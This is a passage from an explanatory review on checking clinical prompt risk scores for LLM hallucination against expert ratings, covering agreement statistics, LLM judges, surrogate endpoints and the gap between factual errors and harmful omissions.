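The risk can change while the user's question and the model stay the same. Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, ran identical prompts on 119 lung cancer cases and changed only the evidence supplied with them. Their index is the fraction of a model's hallucination that disappears when it has the right evidence:

index = (rate without evidence − rate with evidence) / rate without evidence

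The index is the proportion by which the hallucination rate falls when the model has the evidence, so a fall from 40% to 10% would give 0.75. Across four models, the index ranged from 0.336 to 0.984. A score based only on the user's question would miss this reduction because it would be the same with and without the evidence.

GPT-5.4-mini had a low index because it tended to decline to answer when it lacked evidence, which left fewer errors for the evidence to remove. A low index therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is dangerous. With evidence, the share of claims that had support ranged from 81.9% to 93.2% across models, a narrower range than the index suggests. A supported claim can still be false if the evidence is wrong.

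The studies of false premises showed that instructions and search can also have large effects. An organization's old risk scores can therefore become wrong as soon as it adds search to its chatbot or rewrites the instructions that accompany every question.

The format of the question also matters, although changing it changes the prompt. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from their exam questions, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Individual models dropped by about 24 to 40 points, and two models built for medicine dropped the most. Some exam questions may be ambiguous without their options, so the drop isn't all due to missing knowledge. Still, a risk estimated from multiple-choice results could be far too low for a patient who types the same question into a chatbot.

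A clinic that changes its model or settings needs newly graded answers. If the new error rate is about 10%, grading 200 answers would measure it to within about four percentage points. That is enough to correct the average score, but the sample would contain only about 20 errors, too few to learn which kinds of prompt have become riskier.

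## How are risk scores checked against experts?

Experts can check a risk score by rating how risky each prompt looks or by grading a model's answers. Only grading the answers shows whether errors occurred. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used either method to check a clinical prompt risk score that doesn't use the model's answers. The closest evidence comes from studies comparing LLM judges with experts, which often find fairly good agreement. But experts also disagree with one another, and some studies measure agreement so leniently that a nearly useless judge could pass.

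### Rating prompts and grading answers

Suppose a patient asks, "How much colchicine can I take for gout while I'm on clarithromycin?" A pharmacist might rate this prompt very risky because the antibiotic can raise colchicine to fatal levels. That rating mixes how bad a wrong answer would be with a guess about how likely one is. Standard drug references warn about this interaction, and a model might repeat the warning correctly every time. Measuring the actual error rate requires collecting and grading answers. Without those grades, researchers can compare a score with experts' opinions by rank correlation, but they can't calculate its AUROC or test its calibration.

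Ni and colleagues came closest to testing a risk score against expert grades. Their annotators graded the answer to every mental health question, but the researchers didn't test a score on new prompts or report how often the annotators agreed. Separately, two of the researchers rated the wording of some prompts to check GPT-4o's ratings. Vankadaru and colleagues did test their probes on medical questions against right and wrong answers, but the labels came from answer keys, and no expert read what the models wrote.

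Some expert ratings cover a question and its answer together. In *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models* (Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote 30 yes-or-no questions about drug interactions in HIV treatment, along with answers and explanations. Six experts, three physicians and three with doctorates in pharmacy, gave each set of question, answer and explanation one score from 1 (nonsensical or incorrect) to 5 (sound and accurate). The average was 3.42. A low score could mean an unrealistic question, a wrong answer or a shallow explanation, so these ratings can't validate a score for the prompts alone or the answers alone.

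### A check that was easy to pass

In the mental health study, two of the authors checked GPT-4o's ratings of prompt wording. They each rated 100 of the same pairs of failed and successful prompts on the same six features, giving 600 ratings per person. Ni and colleagues counted two scores as a match if they were no more than one point apart. By that standard, the two humans matched each other 78.3% of the time, and GPT-4o matched the rounded average of their scores 92.8% of the time.

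Counting scores within one point of each other as agreement is lenient on a four-point scale. Two raters can give 16 combinations of scores, and 10 of those are identical or adjacent, so raters who chose uniformly at random would agree 62.5% of the time. The two humans differed by at least two points on 130 of the 600 ratings. They therefore agreed 78.3% of the time, which is only about 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

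GPT-4o's higher figure doesn't show that it rates prompts better than people do. Averaging two people's scores pulls the result toward the middle of the scale, and middle scores are easier to match because 1, 2 and 3 are all within a point of 2, while only 0 and 1 are within a point of 0. Even if both people had rated at random, a judge that gave every pair the same middle score could have come within a point of their rounded average 94% of the time.

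The humans presumably did not rate at random, so this is no evidence that GPT-4o was guessing. But the 92.8% can't show that GPT-4o could distinguish more ambiguous prompts from less ambiguous ones. Some features also varied very little. GPT-4o's average score for contradiction was 0.03 for factual errors and 0.15 for omissions, and if the humans also saw almost no contradictions, about a sixth of the matches were almost guaranteed. A rank correlation for each feature would have been a much harder test.

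### How disagreement limits the result

Even a perfect score can't agree perfectly with noisy ratings. The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the items, as opposed to random error. Reliability limits the correlation that a study can observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the ratings)

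Random error in two sets of numbers shrinks the correlation between them, an effect statisticians call attenuation. A correlation is how much the two sets vary together divided by how much each varies on its own. Random error increases the variation of each set but, on average, not the variation they share.

If the experts' ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the score has one of 0.9, a score that measured exactly what the experts were trying to rate would correlate with their ratings at about 0.67, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. An observed correlation of 0.60 would then imply a true one of about 0.89, which is 0.60 divided by 0.67. This correction can mislead because it assumes that the experts' errors are unrelated to the score's. If both overrate long prompts, the observed correlation can even exceed 0.67.

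The HIV ratings show how low these limits can be. Prosperi and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters rank the items identically. The six experts' W was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.52. Six random rankings would give a W of about 0.17, so 0.44 is less agreement than it seems. It corresponds to an average rank correlation between two experts of roughly (6 × 0.44 − 1) / 5, or 0.33.

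If one expert's reliability is 0.33, even a perfect risk score would correlate with that expert's ratings at only about 0.57. Averaging all six experts' ratings cancels some of the noise, raising the reliability to about 0.75 and the limit to 0.86. The experts agreed less on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened under a different treatment. The W of 0.33 for those questions implies limits of about 0.44 for one expert and 0.77 for six.

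More raters can't resolve every disagreement. One question concerned a patient with a history of muscle disease who took bictegravir for HIV and developed muscle damage after starting atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug. The task was to decide whether the patient would have avoided the damage without atorvastatin. The model that wrote the question answered "no", and all but one of the experts rated its response highly. Several pointed out that the two drugs don't interact. But atorvastatin can damage muscle by itself, and one expert thought that ignoring this justified a low score. In 50 other model runs, the answer was "yes" 43 times and uncertain the other 7. The dispute was partly about whether the question concerned atorvastatin itself or its interaction with bictegravir. The attenuation formula treats such a dispute as random error, but averaging more ratings would only show which interpretation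 more experts favor.

Experts can agree much better when they grade answers for a specific fault. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, raters decided whether each of 1,876 answers contained a hallucination, and they initially disagreed on only 81. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.906. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

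kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The raters agreed on 95.7% of answers. With 37% of answers finally labeled as hallucinations, about 54% agreement would be expected by chance. Labels this reliable would barely limit a test of a risk score.

Reliability also depends on which items the raters see. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) had 12 physicians grade the risk of 840 model outputs on four levels. More than one physician graded 90 of the outputs, and their agreement was 0.848 by Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. Alpha varied by task, from 0.943 for Spanish translations of hospital notes to 0.560 for single-question summaries of patients' messages, though each task had only 15 outputs with multiple grades.

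The researchers instructed the models to insert errors of varying severity, and physicians can easily agree that a disastrous output is worse than a clean one. If 0.848 is a rough estimate of reliability, about 85% of the variation came from real differences and 15% from noise. If a clinic's ordinary outputs had only a quarter as much real variation in risk and the same amount of noise, reliability would fall to about 0.59. A reliability estimate from outputs with planted errors therefore shouldn't be used in the attenuation formula for ordinary prompts.

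*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) scores answers for language that could lead to harm if someone acted on it, such as treatment instructions. It does not label correctness, partly because expert annotators disagree so much. This removes the need for experts, but the score then measures risky language instead of factual error, and *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* reports a near-zero correlation between the two.

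### How closely LLM judges match experts

When a study needs thousands of graded answers, researchers may use an LLM judge, and the judge's agreement with experts then becomes part of the evidence for the risk score. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026 and compared 13 that reported a correlation between a judge's scores and experts' scores. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The median is only a rough summary because it combines ten Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the scores follow a straight line, with three rank correlations.

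Agreement with experts varied widely by task. GPT-4o reached 0.48 on counseling responses rated for five aspects of safety, while DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.94 on one part of a psychosocial safety rubric. Some of the low figures may also reflect disagreement among the experts. If the experts' ratings had a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.77.

A median of 0.69 is too low for a judge to replace experts without a further check. Suppose a risk score has a correlation of 0.60 with a judge's grades, and those grades have a correlation of 0.69 with experts' grades. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the score, the score's correlation with the experts' grades is 0.60 × 0.69, or about 0.41. Without that assumption, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.99, because the score may be predicting mostly the judge's mistakes or mostly its correct grades. Finding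 out which requires a sample of expert grades.

Simple agreement rates look better than the correlations, with a median of 83% in another group of 13 studies, but they depend heavily on how agreement is defined. In one study in the review by Li and colleagues, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. When experts split on a yes-or-no question, either answer matches at least one of them, so the looser definition always counts the judge as agreeing on these cases, which are the hardest. In another study, 80% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only 0.59, which implies that about half of the judgments would have matched by chance.

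An automated judge that agrees well with human reviewers on one set of items may agree less on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 on concepts that researchers had altered. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* compares an automated judge's hallucination scores with a clinical reviewer's. The rank correlation was 0.901 for the baseline model but 0.725 to 0.813 for three improved versions.

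The paper suggests that the judge may be less reliable on more complex or nuanced outputs. Another possible reason is that the improved versions' hallucination scores varied less than half as much as the baseline's, which left fewer real differences to agree on. Lower variation can't be the whole explanation, because the version with the least variation had the highest of the three correlations.

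### When the average hides the errors

*MEDIC* (Kanithi, Christophe and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for clinical language models, checked three judges against one practicing clinician. The clinician and the judges scored answers to 73 open-ended clinical questions from 1 to 5. The table shows each judge's average score minus the clinician's. The standard deviation of the individual differences, calculated from the published confidence intervals, is in parentheses.

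| Quality rated | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient safety | 0.03 (1.2) | 0.36 (1.0) | −0.07 (1.1) |
| Risk mitigation | −0.71 (0.9) | 0.45 (0.8) | −0.55 (0.8) |
| Practicality | −0.94 (1.4) | −0.83 (1.4) | −1.14 (1.4) |

The paper concludes that the "minimal deviations confirm the reliability" of the judges. An average difference can't confirm reliability, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A judge that scored half the answers two points too high and the other half two points too low would have an average difference of zero.

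Similarly, Llama's average score for patient safety was only 0.03 points from the clinician's, but its scores for individual answers typically differed from the clinician's by more than a point. Those individual scores were no more accurate than its scores for risk mitigation, where its average was 0.71 points below the clinician's. Kanithi and colleagues don't report a correlation for this comparison, so it isn't clear whether any of the judges could tell the safer answers from the more dangerous ones. Nobody can estimate how reliable the human scores are either, because only one clinician scored the answers.

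A correlation does not show whether a judge is consistently harsher or more lenient than the clinician. A judge that scored every answer exactly one point lower than the clinician would still have a perfect correlation. A useful comparison would include the correlation, the average difference between their scores, and the typical size of individual differences.

### Judges that agree with themselves but not with others

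A model acting as judge can be very consistent and still be wrong. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models score 122 patient summaries written by medical students, five times each. Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost identical scores every time, but with the best of four prompts it matched the experts' agreed scores only 71% of the time. The four models ranged from 60% to 77%. Asking Claude to score the summaries again would not have helped much, because it would have repeated the same mistakes.

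Judges may also disagree with one another. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used a small Llama model to generate 3.2 million mental health prompts and collected 29,256 answers to some of them. Three small models then labeled whether the answers advised managing symptoms at home, visiting a clinic, or using a medical resource such as a lab test. The average kappa between the models was 0.118. If that were the reliability of one model's labels, even a perfect score could correlate with those labels at only about 0.34.

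Two of the models agreed on 97.6% of the labels for medical resources, yet their kappa was zero. Nearly all the labels were "no", so labeling everything "no" would have produced just as much agreement. This problem is common when the outcome is rare, as factual errors often are.

The choice of judge could also reverse a conclusion about prompts. According to one model, answers to prompts that lacked detail recommended a clinic visit more often than answers to detailed prompts. According to another, the same answers showed the opposite, and both differences were statistically significant. These labels describe the advice, not its accuracy. The models also had at most 13 billion parameters, and stronger judges would probably agree more. But someone who used a single judge to learn which wording is risky could get the direction of an effect wrong. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges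 and publishing how well they agree, although judges can agree and still be wrong.

### Do clinicians prefer accurate answers?

Asking clinicians which answer they prefer is quicker than asking them to check every claim. *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) tested whether clinicians prefer more accurate answers. Clinicians ranked anonymous answers from eight models, labeled unsupported claims, and rated each answer good, okay or bad.

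Models that hallucinated less tended to get better usefulness ratings. The rank correlation between a model's hallucination rate and its average rating was −0.71, with a p-value of 0.058. This is weak evidence because there were only eight models, and an approximate 95% confidence interval would run from −0.94 to about zero. The two measures also aren't independent, since the clinicians judged both hallucinations and usefulness. And a correlation across model averages doesn't show that a clinician would prefer the more accurate of two answers to the same question.

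An earlier experiment in the same paper shows that a rating of one quality can be a poor guide to another. Llama 70B wrote 5,543 question-answer pairs from textbook passages, and medically trained annotators found hallucinations in 1,090 of them (19.7%). The annotators also gave 98.8% of the pairs the top rating for relevance to general practice. Only 67 pairs got a lower rating, so at least 1,023 of the pairs with hallucinations had the top one. The relevance ratings would therefore have been useless for finding the hallucinations, which the annotators recorded separately.

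The paper reports the annotators' agreement on relevance as 0.94 by one version of kappa and 0.015 by another. Annotators disagreed on only 2.9% of the pairs that two people rated. The lower figure is more informative because almost every rating was a 5, so chance alone would produce about that much agreement.

Clinicians agreed much less about which answers were best. Kendall's tau, which compares how two people order every pair of items, ranged from 0.06 to 0.18 across types of question. Two clinicians therefore put a pair of answers in the same order only about 53% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They agreed more when labeling answers good, okay or bad, with kappas of 0.57 to 0.61.

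Averaging made the rankings of whole models far more stable. Colelough and colleagues found that the five busiest annotators, who each made more than 400 judgments, all ranked the models much as the whole group did (tau above 0.82). This agreement was somewhat inflated because the group's ranking included their own judgments. Hundreds of noisy opinions can therefore produce a fairly consistent ranking of eight models. A study checking risk scores for individual prompts would need many opinions on each prompt to get the same benefit, but this experiment had at most two rankings per question.

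## Why does agreement with experts not establish safety?

Even if many careful experts rated every prompt and a risk score closely matched their ratings, the score could still be unsafe to rely on. Its few large mistakes could all be on the most dangerous prompts. It could rank the prompts correctly but underestimate every risk. The experts and the score could be wrong about the same prompts. A score that tracks errors on one set of prompts can also stop tracking them once someone rewrites those prompts.

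### The worst prompts barely affect the correlation

Suppose experts rank 1,000 prompts from most to least dangerous. A score puts them in exactly the same order, except that it places the ten most dangerous last. Each of those ten ends up 990 places from where the experts put it, and each of the other 990 moves up ten places. The squared differences add up to 10 × 990² + 990 × 10², or 9,900,000, so Spearman's rho is:

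1 − 6 × 9,900,000 / (1,000 × (1,000² − 1)) = 0.94

Most researchers would call this excellent agreement, but a clinic that reviewed the prompts in order of score would have to read 990 before reaching any of the ten most dangerous. If the score ranked only the most dangerous prompt last and kept the others in the correct order, rho would be 0.994.

A score can also be useful despite agreeing poorly with experts overall. If it ranked the ten most dangerous of 1,000 prompts at the top and ordered the other 990 at random, its rho would be about 0.03, but the clinic would find all ten by reading the first ten prompts.

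The example is deliberately extreme. If the score's disagreements with the experts were random and followed a bell curve, a score with a rho of 0.94 would almost always have all ten in its top 100. So the argument matters only if a score's mistakes tend to fall on dangerous prompts, and there is good reason to expect this with clinical prompts. A score based on wording rates short, clear and specific questions as safe, and the question by Lu and colleagues about the nonexistent "CRHI" index is all three. This kind of error could put a whole class of dangerous prompts at the bottom of the list.

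Real disagreements can be concentrated in a similar way. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a survey that 137 primary care physicians had answered in 2017. The survey asked which preventive services, such as advice on diet or exercise, they would discuss with two hypothetical patients in a long or a short visit. The models' rankings correlated with the physicians' at an average rho of 0.83.

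When most physicians agreed on whether to discuss a service, the models matched them in 197 of 210 comparisons. When the physicians were more divided, the models matched them in only 30 of 140, a gap that can't be seen from the 0.83. Much of that gap involved advice on diet, exercise and weight in short visits, which 38% of the physicians and 8.8% of the models' simulated physicians would have discussed.

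Researchers can test directly whether a judge catches seriously wrong answers. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes an experiment by Diekmann and colleagues with five openly available judges. The judges matched the experts' typical label 97.6% of the time on whether answers to patients' questions fit the scientific consensus. But seriously wrong answers were rare, so a judge that missed all of them could also have scored well. Diekmann and colleagues therefore created 35 plausible answers that contradicted the consensus. The judges flagged almost all of them, and the one failure concerned how Kyasanur Forest disease spreads.

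The test with 35 planted falsehoods is better evidence than the 97.6%, although it can't represent every kind of dangerous mistake. The judges also saw the answers. The equivalent test for an answer-free score would use prompts known to produce serious errors.

### The right order can come with the wrong level

Medical researchers have long known that two measurements can correlate closely without agreeing. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Readings from 17 people had a correlation of 0.94, and the average difference between the meters was only 2.1 liters per minute. To find out how far apart individual readings could be, Bland and Altman calculated limits of agreement:

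limits of agreement = average difference ± 2 × standard deviation of the differences

If the differences between the two meters' readings follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should fall within two standard deviations of their mean. The standard deviation was 38.8 liters per minute, so one meter could read almost 80 liters per minute higher or lower than the other. Bland and Altman considered this unacceptable for clinical use.

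A risk score that is always half the true risk correlates perfectly with the true risk. But a clinic that used it to skip review for prompts scored at 5% or below would accept true risks of up to 10%.

A wide range of cases raises the correlation, just as planted errors can make raters look more reliable than they would be on ordinary answers. For the breathing meters, the correlation was 0.88 among people with readings below 500, 0.90 among those with higher readings, and 0.94 for everyone, even though the meters agreed no better across the whole group than within each half.

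A recent example comes from Every Cure, a nonprofit that looks for new uses for existing drugs. In *Quantify unmet medical need across the disease landscape*, Sharp, Fragola and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate 40 diseases on 11 aspects of medical need, from 1 (lowest need) to 5 (highest), and compared its ratings with those of experts. The table shows four of the aspects. The average differences combine the published figures for the study's two groups of diseases.

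| Aspect of need | Rank correlation | GPT-4o's average minus experts' | Typical gap for one disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 0.85 | +0.55 | 0.78 |
| Healthy years of life lost | 0.82 | +0.75 | 0.85 |
| Side effects of treatment | 0.67 | +1.25 | 1.40 |
| Whether treatment changes the disease's course | 0.04 | −0.32 | 1.38 |

GPT-4o ranked the diseases by mortality much as the experts did, but on average it rated mortality about half a point too high and lost years of healthy life three quarters of a point too high. Both differences were statistically significant. Overrating would make a risk score too cautious and waste reviewers' time. Underrating every disease by the same amount would be dangerous in a risk score, but it would have produced the same correlations with the experts' ratings.

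The last row has the opposite problem. GPT-4o's average was fairly close to the experts', but its ordering was almost unrelated to theirs. Sharp and colleagues write that no aspect had both a low correlation and a significant difference in level, but their results seem to include two that did: how often patients need treatment (a correlation of 0.05) and how secure the drug supply is (0.23). They also used 30 of the 40 diseases to adjust their prompts, so agreement on new diseases could be lower.

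A score that is too low by the same factor everywhere is easier to fix than one that misses particular kinds of risky prompts. A sample of graded answers is enough to correct the uniform error, as it is after a change of model. Expert ratings can't replace those grades, because the experts may underestimate the risk too.

### Experts and scores can make the same mistake

When two sources agree, the simplest explanation is often that both are right. That explanation is weaker if they would tend to make the same mistakes. An expert who rates a prompt and a score that uses only its text both depend on how the prompt reads. A simple model separates this from the real risk:

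expert rating = true risk + misleading appearance + expert's own error

score = true risk + misleading appearance + score's own error

A score can agree with experts' ratings because both reflect a prompt's true risk, or because the same misleading features of the prompt make both too high or too low. Suppose true risk accounts for 20% of the variation in both the score and the ratings, misleading features for 60%, and separate errors for the remaining 20%. If these parts are unrelated, the score has a correlation of 0.80 with the experts' ratings but only 0.45 with the true risk. If true risk instead accounts for 80% and misleading features for none, the correlation with the ratings is still 0.80, but the correlation with the true risk is 0.89. Both cases would look the same in a study that measures only agreement with experts.

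There is some evidence that people can partly predict which questions models will get wrong. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting text, and estimated how difficult people would expect each question to be. Models made more errors on questions that people expected to be harder.

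But the questions that looked easy weren't safe. No model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% of the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. People checking the models' answers also often accepted wrong ones. Only easy additions and a range of anagrams, which are simple to verify, came close to being safe.

Human raters and a score built to imitate them would both miss errors on questions that look easy. However, most of the participants were not experts, and current models are far more accurate. The closest medical evidence is Xiong and colleagues' work on licensing exams, where a question's difficulty for people was only weakly related to whether models got it wrong.

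Detecting a shared mistake requires a standard independent of both the experts and the score. Avnat and colleagues used earlier researchers' estimates of how many years of life each preventive service would add for each patient. By that standard, physicians gave lifestyle advice too little priority, and the models gave it even less. Rankings from models that reason before answering had a correlation of about 0.90 with the physicians' rankings, compared with about 0.79 for other models. Without the life-year estimates, that closer agreement would have looked like a sign of quality.

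The researchers gave the models some encouragement to imitate physicians by telling them to answer as physicians with particular backgrounds and to follow 2017 guidelines. But the models didn't copy all of the physicians' weaknesses. Several models chose services that added more years of life on average than the physicians' choices, partly because these models chose fewer services.

Experts and models may also learn from the same sources. Sharp and colleagues' experts consulted published research and clinical guidelines, and language models train on biomedical text. The researchers warn that a model's ratings may repeat priorities already in the medical literature, which they call "epistemic circularity". The researchers also revised each prompt about seven times on average to bring GPT-4o's ratings closer to the experts'. Such tuning can pass on the experts' mistakes along with their knowledge.

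A language model that scores prompts may miss outdated information that it shares with the answering model, as well as invented details. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that errors were concentrated in questions that required calculating probabilities from new evidence or involved changing scientific knowledge.

#### When fluent answers mislead a judge

*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges recognize bad answers that read well. GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model, diagnosed 40 rare cases, each in five versions with progressively less information. Two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the answers on seven qualities, including diagnostic accuracy, reasoning and clarity. The researchers then gave four LLM judges the correct diagnoses and 142 failures, which the experts had scored at 0.25 or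 lower out of 1. A judge's score of 0.75 or higher counted as a pass.

| Judge | Failures passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 (48%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 80 of 141 (57%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 126 of 142 (89%) |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | 138 of 138 (100%) |

Even the strictest judge passed nearly half of the failures. The paper describes them all as clinically incorrect, but they include answers that scored low on any of the seven qualities. GPT-4o-mini passed only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97% of the failures in considering alternative diagnoses. It was much stricter when it could compare an answer with the correct diagnosis than when it had to judge the reasoning for itself.

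The experts caught all of these failures, so they are not examples of a mistake that experts and judges share. The experts also distinguished clear writing from accurate medicine. When GPT-4o-mini had the least information, they gave it an average of 0.88 for clarity but only 0.45 for diagnostic accuracy. The results do suggest that LLM judges can reward text that merely reads well. The judges were small or older models and the cases were unusually hard, so a current judge would probably miss fewer failures.

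Researchers could test whether a score and its expert raters share a mistake about prompts by including some prompts that look alarming but that the model answers correctly, and others that look harmless but lead to errors. If the score followed the experts' ratings instead of the graded answers on both kinds, their agreement would be evidence of a shared mistake.

### A correlate is not a surrogate

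After a heart attack, people who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress these beats, expecting them to save lives. The drugs more than doubled the death rate in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking flecainide or encainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

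Extra heartbeats were a surrogate endpoint, a measure researchers use in place of the outcome they care about because it is quicker, cheaper or easier to observe. *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) explains that correlation with the outcome isn't enough to make a surrogate valid, a point later researchers often quote as "a correlate does not a surrogate make." For a surrogate to be valid, a treatment's effect on it has to predict the treatment's effect on the real outcome.

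Baker and Kramer (2003) showed in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* that even a perfect correlation can fail in this way. Their argument applies to clinical prompts if the "treatment" is a rewrite and the outcome is a factual error. In this invented example, the error rate is exactly proportional to the risk score in both sets of prompts, so the correlation within each set is 1.

| Prompts | Average risk score | Error rate per point of score | Average error rate |
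|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 0.2% | 10% |
| Rewritten | 30 | 0.5% | 15% |

Rewriting lowers the average score by 20 points, which looks like a large improvement, but the error rate goes up by half.

A rewrite could lower a prompt's risk score without making the prompt safer. For example, a patient might give a false dose limit by writing, "I think I read somewhere that the limit is 8 grams a day?" An editing program changes this to "The limit is 8 grams a day." The new version is shorter and clearer, so a score based on wording might fall. But the risk of an error could rise, because models in *MedMisBench* accepted false statements far more often when the prompt stated them as facts than when it presented them as a patient's belief.

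The rewrite could also change what a high score means. Baker and Kramer describe a trial of finasteride in which fewer men developed prostate cancer on the drug than on a placebo, but more of the cancers that did develop were high-grade. The number of cancers alone therefore couldn't show whether the drug would prevent deaths. Similarly, rewriting might fix many vague but harmless prompts, so a larger share of the prompts still scored as risky would be dangerous.

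Ross Prentice proposed a condition in 1989 that rules out these problems. Applied to prompts, it is:

P(error | score, version) = P(error | score)

The condition means that knowing a prompt's version (original or rewritten) doesn't help predict its risk once its score is known. The example in the table doesn't meet this condition, because a prompt scored 30 has a 6% error rate if it is original and 15% if it is rewritten. If the condition held and the correlation were perfect, a lower average score would mean fewer errors.

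A surrogate that doesn't meet the condition can still be useful if researchers can use earlier studies to predict how the score will relate to errors after a rewrite. Baker and Kramer think this is rarely possible in medicine, because different treatments can change the relation in different ways. Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. Hormone therapy with estrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but a randomized trial found that it increased heart problems. Likewise, lower scores might mean fewer errors when editors add missing test results to prompts, but not when they shorten the prompts.

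Expert ratings are themselves a surrogate for errors, so a study that only compares scores with those ratings does not show whether higher-scored prompts produce more errors, or whether changes that lower the score also reduce errors. These correspond to the patient-level and treatment-level questions about surrogates in medicine. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* notes that surrogates are usually acceptable for individual patients but more rarely for the effects of treatments. To find out whether changes that lower the score also reduce errors, researchers would have to grade answers before and after several kinds of change.

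### When an imperfect surrogate is still useful

A surrogate that fails as a target for treatment can still help identify what to check first. CAST showed that suppressing frequent extra heartbeats with these drugs didn't protect patients, but it didn't show that doctors were wrong to worry about patients who had them. A risk score could likewise help decide which answers an expert should read first.

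Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a clinic has time to check 200. Checking 200 at random would find about ten of the wrong answers. If the clinic instead checks the answers to the 200 highest-scored prompts and finds 20 wrong ones, it has found about twice as many errors with the same amount of work, but it has still missed 30.

This defense holds if the clinic would check only 200 answers anyway and nobody treats a low score as proof of safety. It also requires graded answers showing that the highest-scored prompts fail more often. Agreement with experts can't establish that, since the experts' ranking may be little better than guessing. The defense fails if the clinic uses the score to justify checking fewer answers, or rewrites prompts to lower their scores and assumes this made them safer.

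Even when used to decide which prompts to check first, the score can be worse than chance at finding the most dangerous ones. In the example where it ranks the ten worst of 1,000 prompts last, checking the 200 highest-scored prompts finds none of them, while checking 200 at random would find two on average. The clinic could reduce this risk by checking the 150 highest-scored prompts and 50 chosen at random from the rest. It would then have about a 46% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and finding even one would show that low scores can't be trusted.

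## Does a low risk of factual error mean a low risk of harm?

A low risk of factual error does not mean a low risk of harm. An answer can be harmful because it omits something vital, even if everything in it is true, and many false statements would never change a patient's treatment. Even a perfect predictor of factual error would therefore miss much of what could injure patients. How much it would miss is uncertain, because researchers have mostly rated how harmful answers could be rather than tracked what happened to people who acted on them.

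### Omissions by topic

In their mental health study, Ni and colleagues counted missing safety guidance as an omission even if the user hadn't asked for it. For example, a reply to a question about self-harm had an omission if it didn't include a crisis line. The table lists the topics in order of factual-error rate.

| Topic | Questions | Factual errors | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific medications | 174 | 10.9% | 13.2% |
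| Finding professional care | 155 | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| Anxiety | 300 | 8.3% | 14.0% |
| Depression | 348 | 7.5% | 18.7% |
| Social life and relationships | 179 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Treatment approaches | 272 | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Crisis and suicidality | 163 | 4.3% | 36.2% |
| Specific comorbidities | 189 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Identity and self-perception | 184 | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| Administrative and legal | 98 | 0.0% | 6.1% |

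The crisis answers had the highest rate of omissions, but a clinic that checked answers topic by topic in this order would read 1,428 others before reaching the first crisis answer. Ranking prompts this way gives an AUROC of about 0.63 for factual errors but only 0.53 for omissions.

Flagging every answer with a factual error would still miss most omissions. Only seven crisis answers contained factual errors, so flagging them could catch at most seven of the 59 omissions in that topic. Across all topics, flagging the 134 answers with factual errors would miss 139 of the 273 omissions even if every flagged answer also had an omission. It would miss about 255 if the two kinds of failure were unrelated.

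Whether the crisis questions are more dangerous overall depends on how harmful each kind of failure is. Factual errors were 6.6 percentage points less common in answers to the crisis questions than in answers to the medication questions, but omissions were 23 points more common. Assuming each kind of failure does the same harm in both topics, the medication questions are riskier only if a factual error does at least 3.5 times as much harm as an omission. But leaving out a crisis line could lead to a death, so omissions in crisis answers probably do more harm than the average omission.

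Omissions are also harder to notice. A patient can look up a suspicious dose, but Ni and colleagues point out that an answer with an omission may still read as coherent and empathetic.

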